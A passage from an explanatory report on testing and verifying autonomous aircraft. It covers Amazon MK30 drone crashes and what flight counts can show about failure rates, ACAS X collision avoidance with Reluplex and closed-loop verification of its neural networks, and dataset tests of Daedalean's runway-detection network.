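Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the software update had made their sensors more easily confused by it. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The RecallCheck copy does not mention rain and lists the weather as good enough for visual flying, which a light shower would not rule out. The software update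 and the wrong altitude are not in dispute.

Amazon had tested the MK30 for light rain by running its motors under water and spraying the drone at different angles and pressures. These tests could show that water would not stop the motors or get into the body, but not that a later version of the software would interpret the lidar correctly, in rain or in dry air.

The older MK27 was also protected by squat switches, two metal prongs under its body that the ground pushed in when it landed. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the drone registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. An Amazon spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading", said that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and called it irresponsible to assume that a different system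 would have prevented the accident.

Amazon also says the MK30's redundant systems prevent any single point of failure from causing a loss of control. Redundancy gives little protection against a design mistake that every copy shares. The second crash, four minutes after the first, is what one would expect from such a mistake.

The update also makes it harder to rely on the earlier test evidence. The altitude reading controlled whether the motors ran, so the drones lost all power even though the motors themselves may have been working. Before the crashes, a change to altitude sensing could reasonably have seemed to leave the evidence about the motors intact. To count old flight hours toward a new version, engineers have to trace everything the changed code can affect and retest those functions. Amazon was testing the upgrade on its own range, away from customers, which is the right place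 to discover such a fault.

Amazon paused its deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the drones' software. It said the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason", according to UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test Crash*. The company was also concerned about dust near Phoenix, which could in rare cases give the drones a wrong altitude reading. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon told Bloomberg that the drones now use several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

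### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making deliveries hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports, an independent index of National Transportation Safety Board records, reproduces the factual report on the first drone (case WPR26LA001). The report describes the sequence of events but does not give a probable cause.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about two kilometres from Amazon's delivery centre |
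| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49 | The drone hits the crane |
| Soon afterwards | A second drone hits the crane while its operator is dealing with the first collision |

Amazon's crews scanned the surroundings each morning and again around midday. The crane had been standing for nearly two hours when the first drone reached it, and the next scan was about two hours away. The sky was clear, the wind was calm and visibility was ten miles.

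The drone's last recorded position was about 46 metres west of the crane, at its planned height of about 61 metres. The crane operator gave a lower height for the collisions, estimating that the drones struck the crane at between 46 and 50 metres and that the crane reached about 60 metres. On either account, the route passed too close to a crane that Amazon did not know was there.

Amazon had tested the drone's ability to avoid other aircraft. In Amazon's description of its safety testing, the head of flight testing says the team flew aeroplanes and helicopters at the drone many times, from different angles and at different heights and speeds. The company also says the MK30 can steer around obstacles such as trampolines and clotheslines as it descends to make a delivery. Neither description covers a stationary obstacle in the middle of a route, such as a crane, which the drone meets while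 cruising, when Amazon says the cameras are used to detect aircraft.

Amazon said in a statement quoted by DroneDJ, "We are confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones." The company added inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes, and according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025), it planned to resume flights two days after the collisions. If the drone was never meant to detect a crane while cruising, the aircraft may have worked as designed and the failure lay in the scanning procedure. That distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but it would not have mattered under the MK27-2 criteria, where any collision is a loss of flight.

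The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes indicated a "systemic problem". Amazon did not divert the second drone in time after losing the first. More frequent scans would shorten the time a new crane can go unnoticed, but only checking for obstacles during the flight would eliminate it.

### Waco, Richardson and Huntington Woods

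The next three accidents happened close to homes. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, delivered a package to a back garden and clipped an internet cable as it climbed away. The cable damaged its propellers, and the drone made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING, the drone does this by switching to vertical flight and using its sensors to find a clear place to land. Amazon had rehearsed the manoeuvre by simulating failures with added difficulties such as fog or a blocked landing area.

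In Waco the tested function worked, but the earlier testing had not ensured that the drone would detect the cable. Amazon's claim about clotheslines concerns the descent, and this drone hit the cable on the way up. Amazon reported the event to the FAA, apologised to the customer and paid for the repair. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB classed the accident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

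In early February 2026, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026) describes a resident's video in which the drone moves slowly towards the side of the building before debris falls. AeroXplorer's *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building* reports that Amazon apologised and said it was investigating the cause. Failure to detect a thin or temporary obstacle is a less plausible explanation here than in Waco or Tolleson, because a building is large, permanent and easy to map. A position error, a control fault or a camera failure would each point to a different gap in the tests, but without a published cause, nobody outside the investigation can tell which test should have revealed the problem.

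The accident in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, resembled the one in Waco but ended worse. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and crashed onto a neighbour's garage, where it became tangled in power lines. The customer said the cable had knocked off a propeller (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). The FAA is investigating. Gil reported on 25 November that the NTSB had not yet decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists both agencies as investigating.

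Amazon had flown tests with a failed engine at the Pendleton range, and two of its drones collided during those tests in September 2024. It is easier for a drone to recover when a motor stops in open air than when a propeller is torn off a few metres from a garage and a power line, where it has very little room. The FAA noted that the area around the range had few or no trees, so flights there provide little evidence of how the drone would perform in gardens full of branches and cables, unless Amazon puts such obstacles on the range.

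After the Michigan crash, Amazon said that safety was its top priority, that incidents were "extremely rare" and that it would use its findings to improve the service. It offered to help pay for repairs to the garage. The customer's home is now on a list of places where the drones do not deliver.

### What 6,000 flights a day could show

Amazon told Gizmodo that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. Under the 3/T rule, Amazon would need about three million flights without a serious failure to show that the rate is below one per million flights. At the current pace, that would take about 500 days.

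| Flights without a serious failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at 6,000 flights a day if the rate were that high |
|---|---|---|
| 6,300, the number Amazon reports from development | 1 in 2,100 flights | Almost three a day |
| 180,000, or 30 days of deliveries | 1 in 60,000 flights | One every ten days |
| 3 million, or 500 days of deliveries | 1 in a million flights | One every five or six months |

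The first row assumes that all the development flights went well, which Amazon does not claim. The second row shows the best result Amazon could demonstrate if it updated its flight software every 30 days and carried no evidence over from one version to the next. A single serious failure would lengthen the 500 days to nearly 800.

A test range cannot host the millions of flights needed. The FAA's review of Pendleton allowed for up to 48 flights a day, five days a week, with ten holidays a year. At that rate, three million flights would take 250 years. Only deliveries to customers can provide that much evidence, so people on the ground are exposed to the risk before anyone has measured it well.

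The delivery areas are also changing as the evidence accumulates. In August 2026 Amazon announced plans to expand to nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year. The FAA's environmental review for Florida covered up to 1,000 flights a day from each of six sites. Together, those sites could match the fleet's present total. More flights would shorten the 500 days, but a good record in the suburbs of Phoenix would be weaker evidence about Florida streets, where the trees, weather and overhead cables are different.

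### Why the known crashes do not give a rate

The reported figures allow only a rough estimate of the crash rate. Two crashes during deliveries in 2026 are described above, one in Richardson and one in Huntington Woods, and Amazon says that it has delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages this year. If each package is one flight, the rate is ten crashes per million flights for 200,000 packages, or about two per million for 900,000. Even if the list of crashes is complete, two events are so few that the 95% upper bound on the rate would be roughly three times as high in each case.

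If Amazon had made 6,000 flights a day since January, it would have flown almost two million times by late November, far more than its own count of packages suggests. The service has evidently grown during the year, so the current rate is of little use for estimating how many flights took place before the Richardson crash.

The list of crashes is probably also incomplete. The Waco accident became public through a video that CNBC obtained, and a bystander happened to film the Richardson crash. A crash in an empty field might go unnoticed. Amazon itself reported the Waco accident to the FAA, so the regulator may have a fuller record than the public.

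People also disagree about what to count. A flight that ended in a "safe contingent landing" after hitting a cable would count as a loss of flight under the MK27-2 criteria, but the NTSB did not consider it worth investigating. The two drones lost in Tolleson could count as two failures or, because both hit the same unnoticed crane, as one. Counting them as two independent failures would make the statistics look more informative than they are.

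Accidents may be extremely rare per flight, as Amazon claims, but at 6,000 flights a day, a rate of ten crashes per million flights would mean one about every 17 days, and a rate of two per million would mean one about every 12 weeks. An outside analyst would need the number of flights for each software version and type of area, and a record of every collision and unplanned landing, to estimate the actual rate.

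### Part 108

Part 108, the FAA's proposed regulation for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, would reduce the need for individual exemptions like Amazon's. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 but missed its 7 December 2026 deadline for issuing the final rule (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the rule since 10 July.

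Under the proposal, a manufacturer would test its drone against FAA-accepted industry standards and submit a declaration that it complies, without needing a type certificate. The value of the declaration would depend on those standards, including whether a collision with an obstacle counts as a failure and how much retesting they require after a software update.

The dispute over the proposal is mainly about collisions with crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions, such as aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport and flights over the most densely populated areas. AOPA wants to keep the existing right-of-way rules and require drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. Manufacturers would then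 have to prove that their sensors can detect aircraft that send no signal, as Amazon tried to do by flying helicopters at its drone. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026.

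## Proofs and simulated encounters for the ACAS X collision avoidance system

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and choose a manoeuvre to avoid it. They act mostly in the last minute before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, also uses left and right turns, because drones often cannot climb or descend fast enough. ACAS sXu is for smaller drones.

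Engineers have evaluated ACAS X with simulated encounters, flight tests and automated searches for failures. Researchers have also used mathematical proof to check neural networks that imitate part of ACAS Xu.

### A table computed in advance

TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s, follows rules written by experts. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and picks the mildest manoeuvre that keeps them far enough apart. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that even a small change to these rules can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. RTCA, which sets standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

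ACAS X uses a table of numbers instead of rules. To compute it, the designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model with four parts:

- The state describes the situation. For turns, it consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated in height, and the previous advisory.
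- The actions are the advisories the system can give.
- The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. It assumes that the intruder accelerates at random and that pilots respond after a random delay.
- The costs are large for a collision and small for an alert, with further small costs for strengthening or reversing one.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to an alert. If flying straight on carries a 0.1% chance of collision, its expected penalty is 10. If a turn cuts the chance to 0.01%, its expected penalty is 2, including the alert, so the system advises a turn. If the chance of collision when flying straight on were only 0.005%, the expected penalty would be 0.5, less than the penalty for an alert, so the system would not issue one.

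A computer works backwards from the moment of collision. It finds the best action for each state just before that moment, uses the resulting penalties to evaluate the states one step earlier, and so on. In flight, the system looks up its current state and chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the penalties over the states it might be in.

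Some results look strange, such as issuing no advisory when a collision is already unavoidable. This can be the best action in the table because an alert would add a penalty without preventing the collision. The table is optimal only for the model and penalties that the designers chose. The designers spent 15 months alternately simulating the system and adjusting it.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

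To test how well the system works, engineers need simulated encounters that resemble real ones. They sample these encounters from an encounter model, which describes statistically how aircraft behave when they are close together. One set of models came from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. One part of such a model draws the starting positions and speeds, keeping real patterns such as that higher aircraft tend to fly faster. Another part moves the aircraft forward step by step. Separate models cover small drones, gliders, balloons and other aircraft. For new types with little data, the modellers rely on expert judgement.

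The engineers run the encounters with and without the system and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet (30 metres) vertically and 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, by the estimate that Katz, Moss and colleagues cite. The main safety score is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

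Suppose that 20,000 of ten million simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system, and 3,000 with it. The risk ratio is 0.15, so the system removes 85% of the risk. Of those 3,000, the system might have failed to prevent 2,600 and caused the other 400, in which the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had done nothing. The ratio would be the same if the system had failed to prevent all 3,000 and caused none.

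The ratio also doesn't show how many collisions to expect. If a drone with a ratio of 0.15 has ten times as many encounters as a drone with no system, it will still be in more collisions.

In simulations, TCAS reduced the risk about eightfold (a risk ratio of about 0.13) when one aircraft had the system, and about 62-fold (0.016) when both had it and both crews obeyed. The larger reduction depends on crews obeying their advisories. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

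Flight tests can show whether the simulated sensors and aircraft behave like the real ones. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns and used the data to correct its models. It then flew the system around the United States for nine months to see how it behaved in ordinary traffic. The scripted encounters could not measure a risk ratio directly, because there were too few of them and they were staged to keep the aircraft safely apart.

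### The standard for smaller drones

The risk ratio is also the basis of F3442, ASTM's detect-and-avoid standard for smaller drones that may meet crewed aircraft. The current edition is *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). It applies to airspace that JARUS describes as low or medium risk, typically below about 1,200 feet (366 metres), or below 400 to 500 feet in the controlled airspace around airports.

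F3442 sets performance limits without prescribing a technology, so a manufacturer can use cameras, radar, radio signals or a combination. Its measures include a risk ratio for a stand-in for mid-air collisions and another for loss of well clear, which occurs when the drone comes closer to another aircraft than a set safe distance. In the compliance method that ASTM (2026) describes, the developer uses flight tests to validate models of the system's parts, then calculates the ratios in fast simulations.

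The F3442 standard (ASTM, 2025) does not cover birds, weather, terrain or obstacles, so a drone that meets it could still hit a crane, as Amazon's drones did in Tolleson. The standard defines a measure for collisions between two drones but does not yet set limits for that measure.

The limits for crewed aircraft may also change. The first task in ASTM's plan for the next edition, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, is to review the risk ratios against newer research. A separate proposal, ASTM's *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, would cover systems that rely on aircraft broadcasting their positions, and its risk criteria may differ from those in F3442.

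A sensor's risk ratio depends on the drone that carries it and the airspace where it flies. *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (NRC Canada, 2024), which reports flight tests of three detect-and-avoid sensors, concluded that every combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs a separate assessment. For example, a camera may detect a light aircraft early enough for an agile multicopter to avoid it, but too late for a drone that turns slowly.

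### Searching for the most likely collision

If near mid-air collisions are rare, a million random encounters may contain very few. Adaptive stress testing searches for them directly, starting with the most likely ones.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains how the method works for ACAS X. The simulator models the sensors, aircraft and pilots, whose behavior depends on random numbers. At each step, a search algorithm picks the seed from which the simulator generates those numbers. The algorithm learns by trial and error to maximize a score, which is the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability, with an infinite penalty if the run ends without a near mid-air collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best score goes to the most probable sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision.

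For example, suppose one path to a near mid-air collision requires a slow pilot response, which happens once in 1,000 encounters. Another requires five independent sensor errors, each with a probability of one in ten, so the probability of all five is one in 100,000. The algorithm selects the path with the slow pilot, which is probably also the one engineers should fix first.

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and tried it on a prototype of ACAS X. Their search found likely near mid-air collisions in encounters with one intruder and with several, and was better at finding them than random simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* also compares ACAS X with TCAS. The comparison matters for the decision to replace TCAS because a failure that both systems share is not a reason to keep TCAS.

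The search finds examples of failures, but it does not estimate how often they occur. It also cannot prove that the system has no failures, because it does not try every possible encounter.

### How Reluplex proves a property of a network

The ACAS Xu table needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate an early version of the table. The networks together take up less than three megabytes.

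Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes the other five variables as inputs and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

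*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that the networks only approximate the table, and that a wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards the intruder. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give a wrong advisory for an input between those they tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that can check every input in a region at once.

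One of the properties they checked is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise clear of conflict. Written as inequalities, the region is

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, where ρ is the distance in feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, where θ is the direction of the intruder in radians and 0 is straight ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10, where ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own and π is exactly opposite
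- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, the two speeds in feet per second.

The solver looks for a counterexample, which is an input in this region for which clear of conflict has the lowest score:

y_clear ≤ y_weak left, y_clear ≤ y_weak right, y_clear ≤ y_strong left, y_clear ≤ y_strong right.

If no such input exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

The difficulty comes from the network's 300 hidden units. Each multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. This function, max(0, x), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its graph bends at zero, so the network is not linear. But if the solver fixes a unit as active (its sum is at least zero) or inactive (its sum is at most zero), that unit becomes linear. Once every unit is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex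 method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether they have a solution.

The paper's toy network shows how this works. It has one input, x, and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is the sum of the two. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

1. The solver looks for a counterexample with an output above 1.
2. It splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, x is at least 0. The second unit's sum, −x, is then at most 0, so the second unit outputs zero. The output is x, which is at most 1, so there is no counterexample in this case.
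3. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0, and the second unit outputs −x. This is also at most 1, so there is no counterexample here either.
4. Both cases have failed to produce a counterexample, so the property is proved.

Two units could have required four cases, but one split settled both. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so avoiding splits is essential. Reluplex first lets the units' inputs and outputs disagree, then repairs the disagreements one by one, and splits on a unit only after five repairs. After each split it tightens the limits on the remaining units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

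Their results from 2017 included these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
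| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time ran out |
| Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the team judged the behaviour acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. Verification alone cannot detect this kind of error.

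Reluplex produced the proofs using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because it is faster. The team monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected a result.

### Why a correct advisory can come too late

The head-on property held for all 42 networks, but satisfying it does little to prevent a collision. In the region it covers, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn in that time would move the aircraft about seven metres sideways, but it needs about 150 metres to avoid a near mid-air collision. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the advisories in the minute before, which the proof doesn't cover.

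Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole encounter. This closed-loop analysis accounts for how each advisory changes the aircraft's path and how the new position changes the next advisory. They made the problem as easy as possible for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions can't be called safe under harder ones.

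Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Take every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other and at the same height, and divide these situations into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used about 1.27 million cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier positions, headings and speeds to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the ones where the networks would have given the advisory that leads into the cell.
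4. Repeat. If no earlier situations are left, the collision can't happen. If the trail leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, the rounded system has allowed a collision.
5. Replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

The method usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters showed that the original networks failed too. In one encounter, a fast intruder came into range and the networks commanded a turn at once, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, but the networks turned it back into danger. Bak and Tran note that the risk ratio can hide this kind of failure, because a system that prevents many collisions can still cause a few.

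A third encounter suggests a fault in how the angle to the intruder is represented. A few seconds before the near mid-air collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. At that moment, the angle jumped from −π to π, two numbers for the same direction, so the networks received very different inputs for nearly identical situations.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system avoids every near mid-air collision when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second). The proof took 32 minutes. However, few drones fly near the speed of sound, and the original networks failed in one encounter at 964 feet per second, just below that range. The proof also applies only to the rounded system. An operator could choose to fly that version, which again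 behaves like a large lookup table.

Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations under the same ideal conditions. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, typically between a slow drone and an intruder flying at around 300 metres per second. Such encounters would be uncommon where most drones fly, so the networks could have a good risk ratio and still be unsafe in part of the range they were trained for. The simulations found no failures with the drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, but Bak and Tran found one at 882 feet per second by working backwards.

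Their result shows that proofs about single advisories, even if all of them are correct, cannot establish that a flight is safe. Proving safety requires a model of how the aircraft moves and a proof about the whole sequence of advisories. The result concerns early prototype networks and does not show that the ACAS Xu table has the same faults.

### What verification tools can handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification tools, which have improved greatly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 and found a counterexample in the other 47. Most of the best tools run on graphics processors, calculate bounds on the output of each layer, and split the problem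 into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. Five of the problem sets were:

| Problem | Parameters | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
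| Traffic signs with slightly altered pixels | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Photographs with slightly altered pixels (VGG16 network) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The best tool solved only 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers, which were chosen partly because a leading tool had failed to solve them in an earlier run. The type of network also matters. Vision transformers, a common modern design for image recognition, are hard to verify, so the proposers made the ones in the competition unusually small.

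For the photographs, a proof shows that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the pixels of one picture, but not that the answer is right for the next picture a drone's camera takes.

Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and most of the others came from one unfinished tool with a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, made none in the main part of the competition. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

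Other studies estimate how often a property fails instead of checking whether it ever does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives an unsafe output. The bounds hold for inputs that follow a stated probability distribution, so they still depend on knowing how often each kind of encounter happens. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, covers these approaches, including searching for failures, estimating their probability and calculating every state that a system can reach.

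The first two rows of the table come closest to proving that a flight is safe, because they include how the system moves as well as what its controller does. They also use the smallest networks in the table. The quadcopter problem models the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate a quadcopter that moves in only two dimensions. The proof applies to a real drone only as far as that imitation is accurate.

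## Dataset tests of a neural network that finds the runway

Developers of vision systems rely on dataset tests, which compare a network's answers with the right ones on a fixed collection of labelled images. They use these tests because engineers cannot write the properties to be checked for camera images of a runway as inequalities, the way they could for ACAS Xu.

Daedalean, a Swiss company, worked with two regulators, EASA and the FAA, to find out how such tests could support the approval of its Visual Landing System. The first project, which EASA announced in 2020, examined the problems that neural networks pose on board aircraft. A second followed in 2021, and *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives an updated account of it. The FAA then joined Daedalean for a year of analysis and flight tests. *Neural Network Based Runway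 Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes this work in detail.

The system guides small aeroplanes towards a runway in daylight, with a camera as its only external sensor. It could take over when GPS fails or somebody jams it. It works in five steps:

1. The camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second.
2. A first network finds runways in each image, and conventional software tracks them from one image to the next.
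3. A second network receives a small crop around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that describe its outline, such as the angle between its two sides.
4. Conventional software looks up the runway's width in a database and calculates where the aircraft is. It needs the width because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away.
5. A filter smooths the result over time.

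### Learning assurance

In ordinary aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. A neural network has millions of parameters that nobody can interpret individually, so EASA and Daedalean proposed controlling the data and training instead, an approach they called learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions the network is designed for (its operational design domain), shows that the data cover them, keeps test images out of the training, estimates how much worse the network could do on new images than on the training images, and monitors the network's inputs in flight.

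Daedalean's domain runs from about 3.7 kilometres to 560 metres before the runway, on a descent of 2.5 to 8 degrees. The sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility must be at least four kilometres, and the runway must have a hard surface and clear markings.

Annotators marked the runway by hand in more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, taking about 20 seconds per image. The team added 30,000 synthetic images. To measure coverage, they divided each of three measures of the aircraft's position into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 boxes. About 700 of them contained at least one image. Most of the empty boxes were positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as a steep approach from well off to one side. The team also found too few images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

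This kind of count can reveal gaps in a dataset, but it is weak evidence that there are none. A box counts as filled even if it holds only one image, and adding more measures quickly leaves a larger share of the boxes empty. If the team had included the aircraft's orientation, for six measures in all, there would have been a million boxes, and 200,000 images could have filled at most a fifth of them. The count also leaves out anything nobody thought to list.

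### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

The developers held back several sets of images from training. The table shows how well the second network located the near end of the runway, at one stage of its development:

| Images held back | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images | Errors within the network's stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
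| Whole landings at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole landings at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The network's median error was about ten times larger on new runways than on random images of familiar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on. Testing on randomly held-back images hides this, because such an image may have been taken a fraction of a second after a training image and look almost identical to it.

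The last column shows how many errors fell within the uncertainty that the network outputs with each estimate. About 68% should, but only 27% did on the new runways, so the network's uncertainty estimates there were much too low.

Learning assurance also requires a final test set that the developers never see during design. Developers who keep adjusting a network until it does well on certain images are indirectly training it on those images. Daedalean left this set out because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have cost too much, so its results come from images its developers had already used to guide the design.

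Outsiders need public data to run their own tests. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides a collection of runway images, most of them synthetic views made from Google Earth, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. It also provides the program that generates the views and marks the runway corners automatically. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows the approach path, adds hundreds of major airports with several runways, and labels each runway as inside the domain or in an extended version of it. It reports that most earlier papers on vision-based landing released neither their code nor their trained networks, so nobody else can test those networks on the new images. Synthetic views are easy to produce, but Daedalean's network did best on synthetic images, so a good score on them may be a poor guide to how a network performs with a real camera at an unfamiliar airport.

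### The flight tests in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing flew 18 approaches in Florida, with FAA staff on board. On a runway for which the network's training data included 25 approaches, the guidance was good except for brief losses in sharp turns. The onboard computer was so slow that it could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds.

At Vero Beach, the aircraft made four approaches to a runway that the network had never seen. The system guided the aircraft well on two of them. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was high, so it gave no guidance, which is the safe response. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

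The second flight took place in glare and at dusk. The system performed well on another unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach, but on two later approaches it locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The FAA pilots also reported that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see.

The report's summary says the system "performed well and failure cases were well understood". The claim about failure cases is fair, since the team traced most failures to a cause. But there were only 18 approaches. Even if all of them had been completed without a failure, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in six.

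### What a 99% detection rate says about a landing

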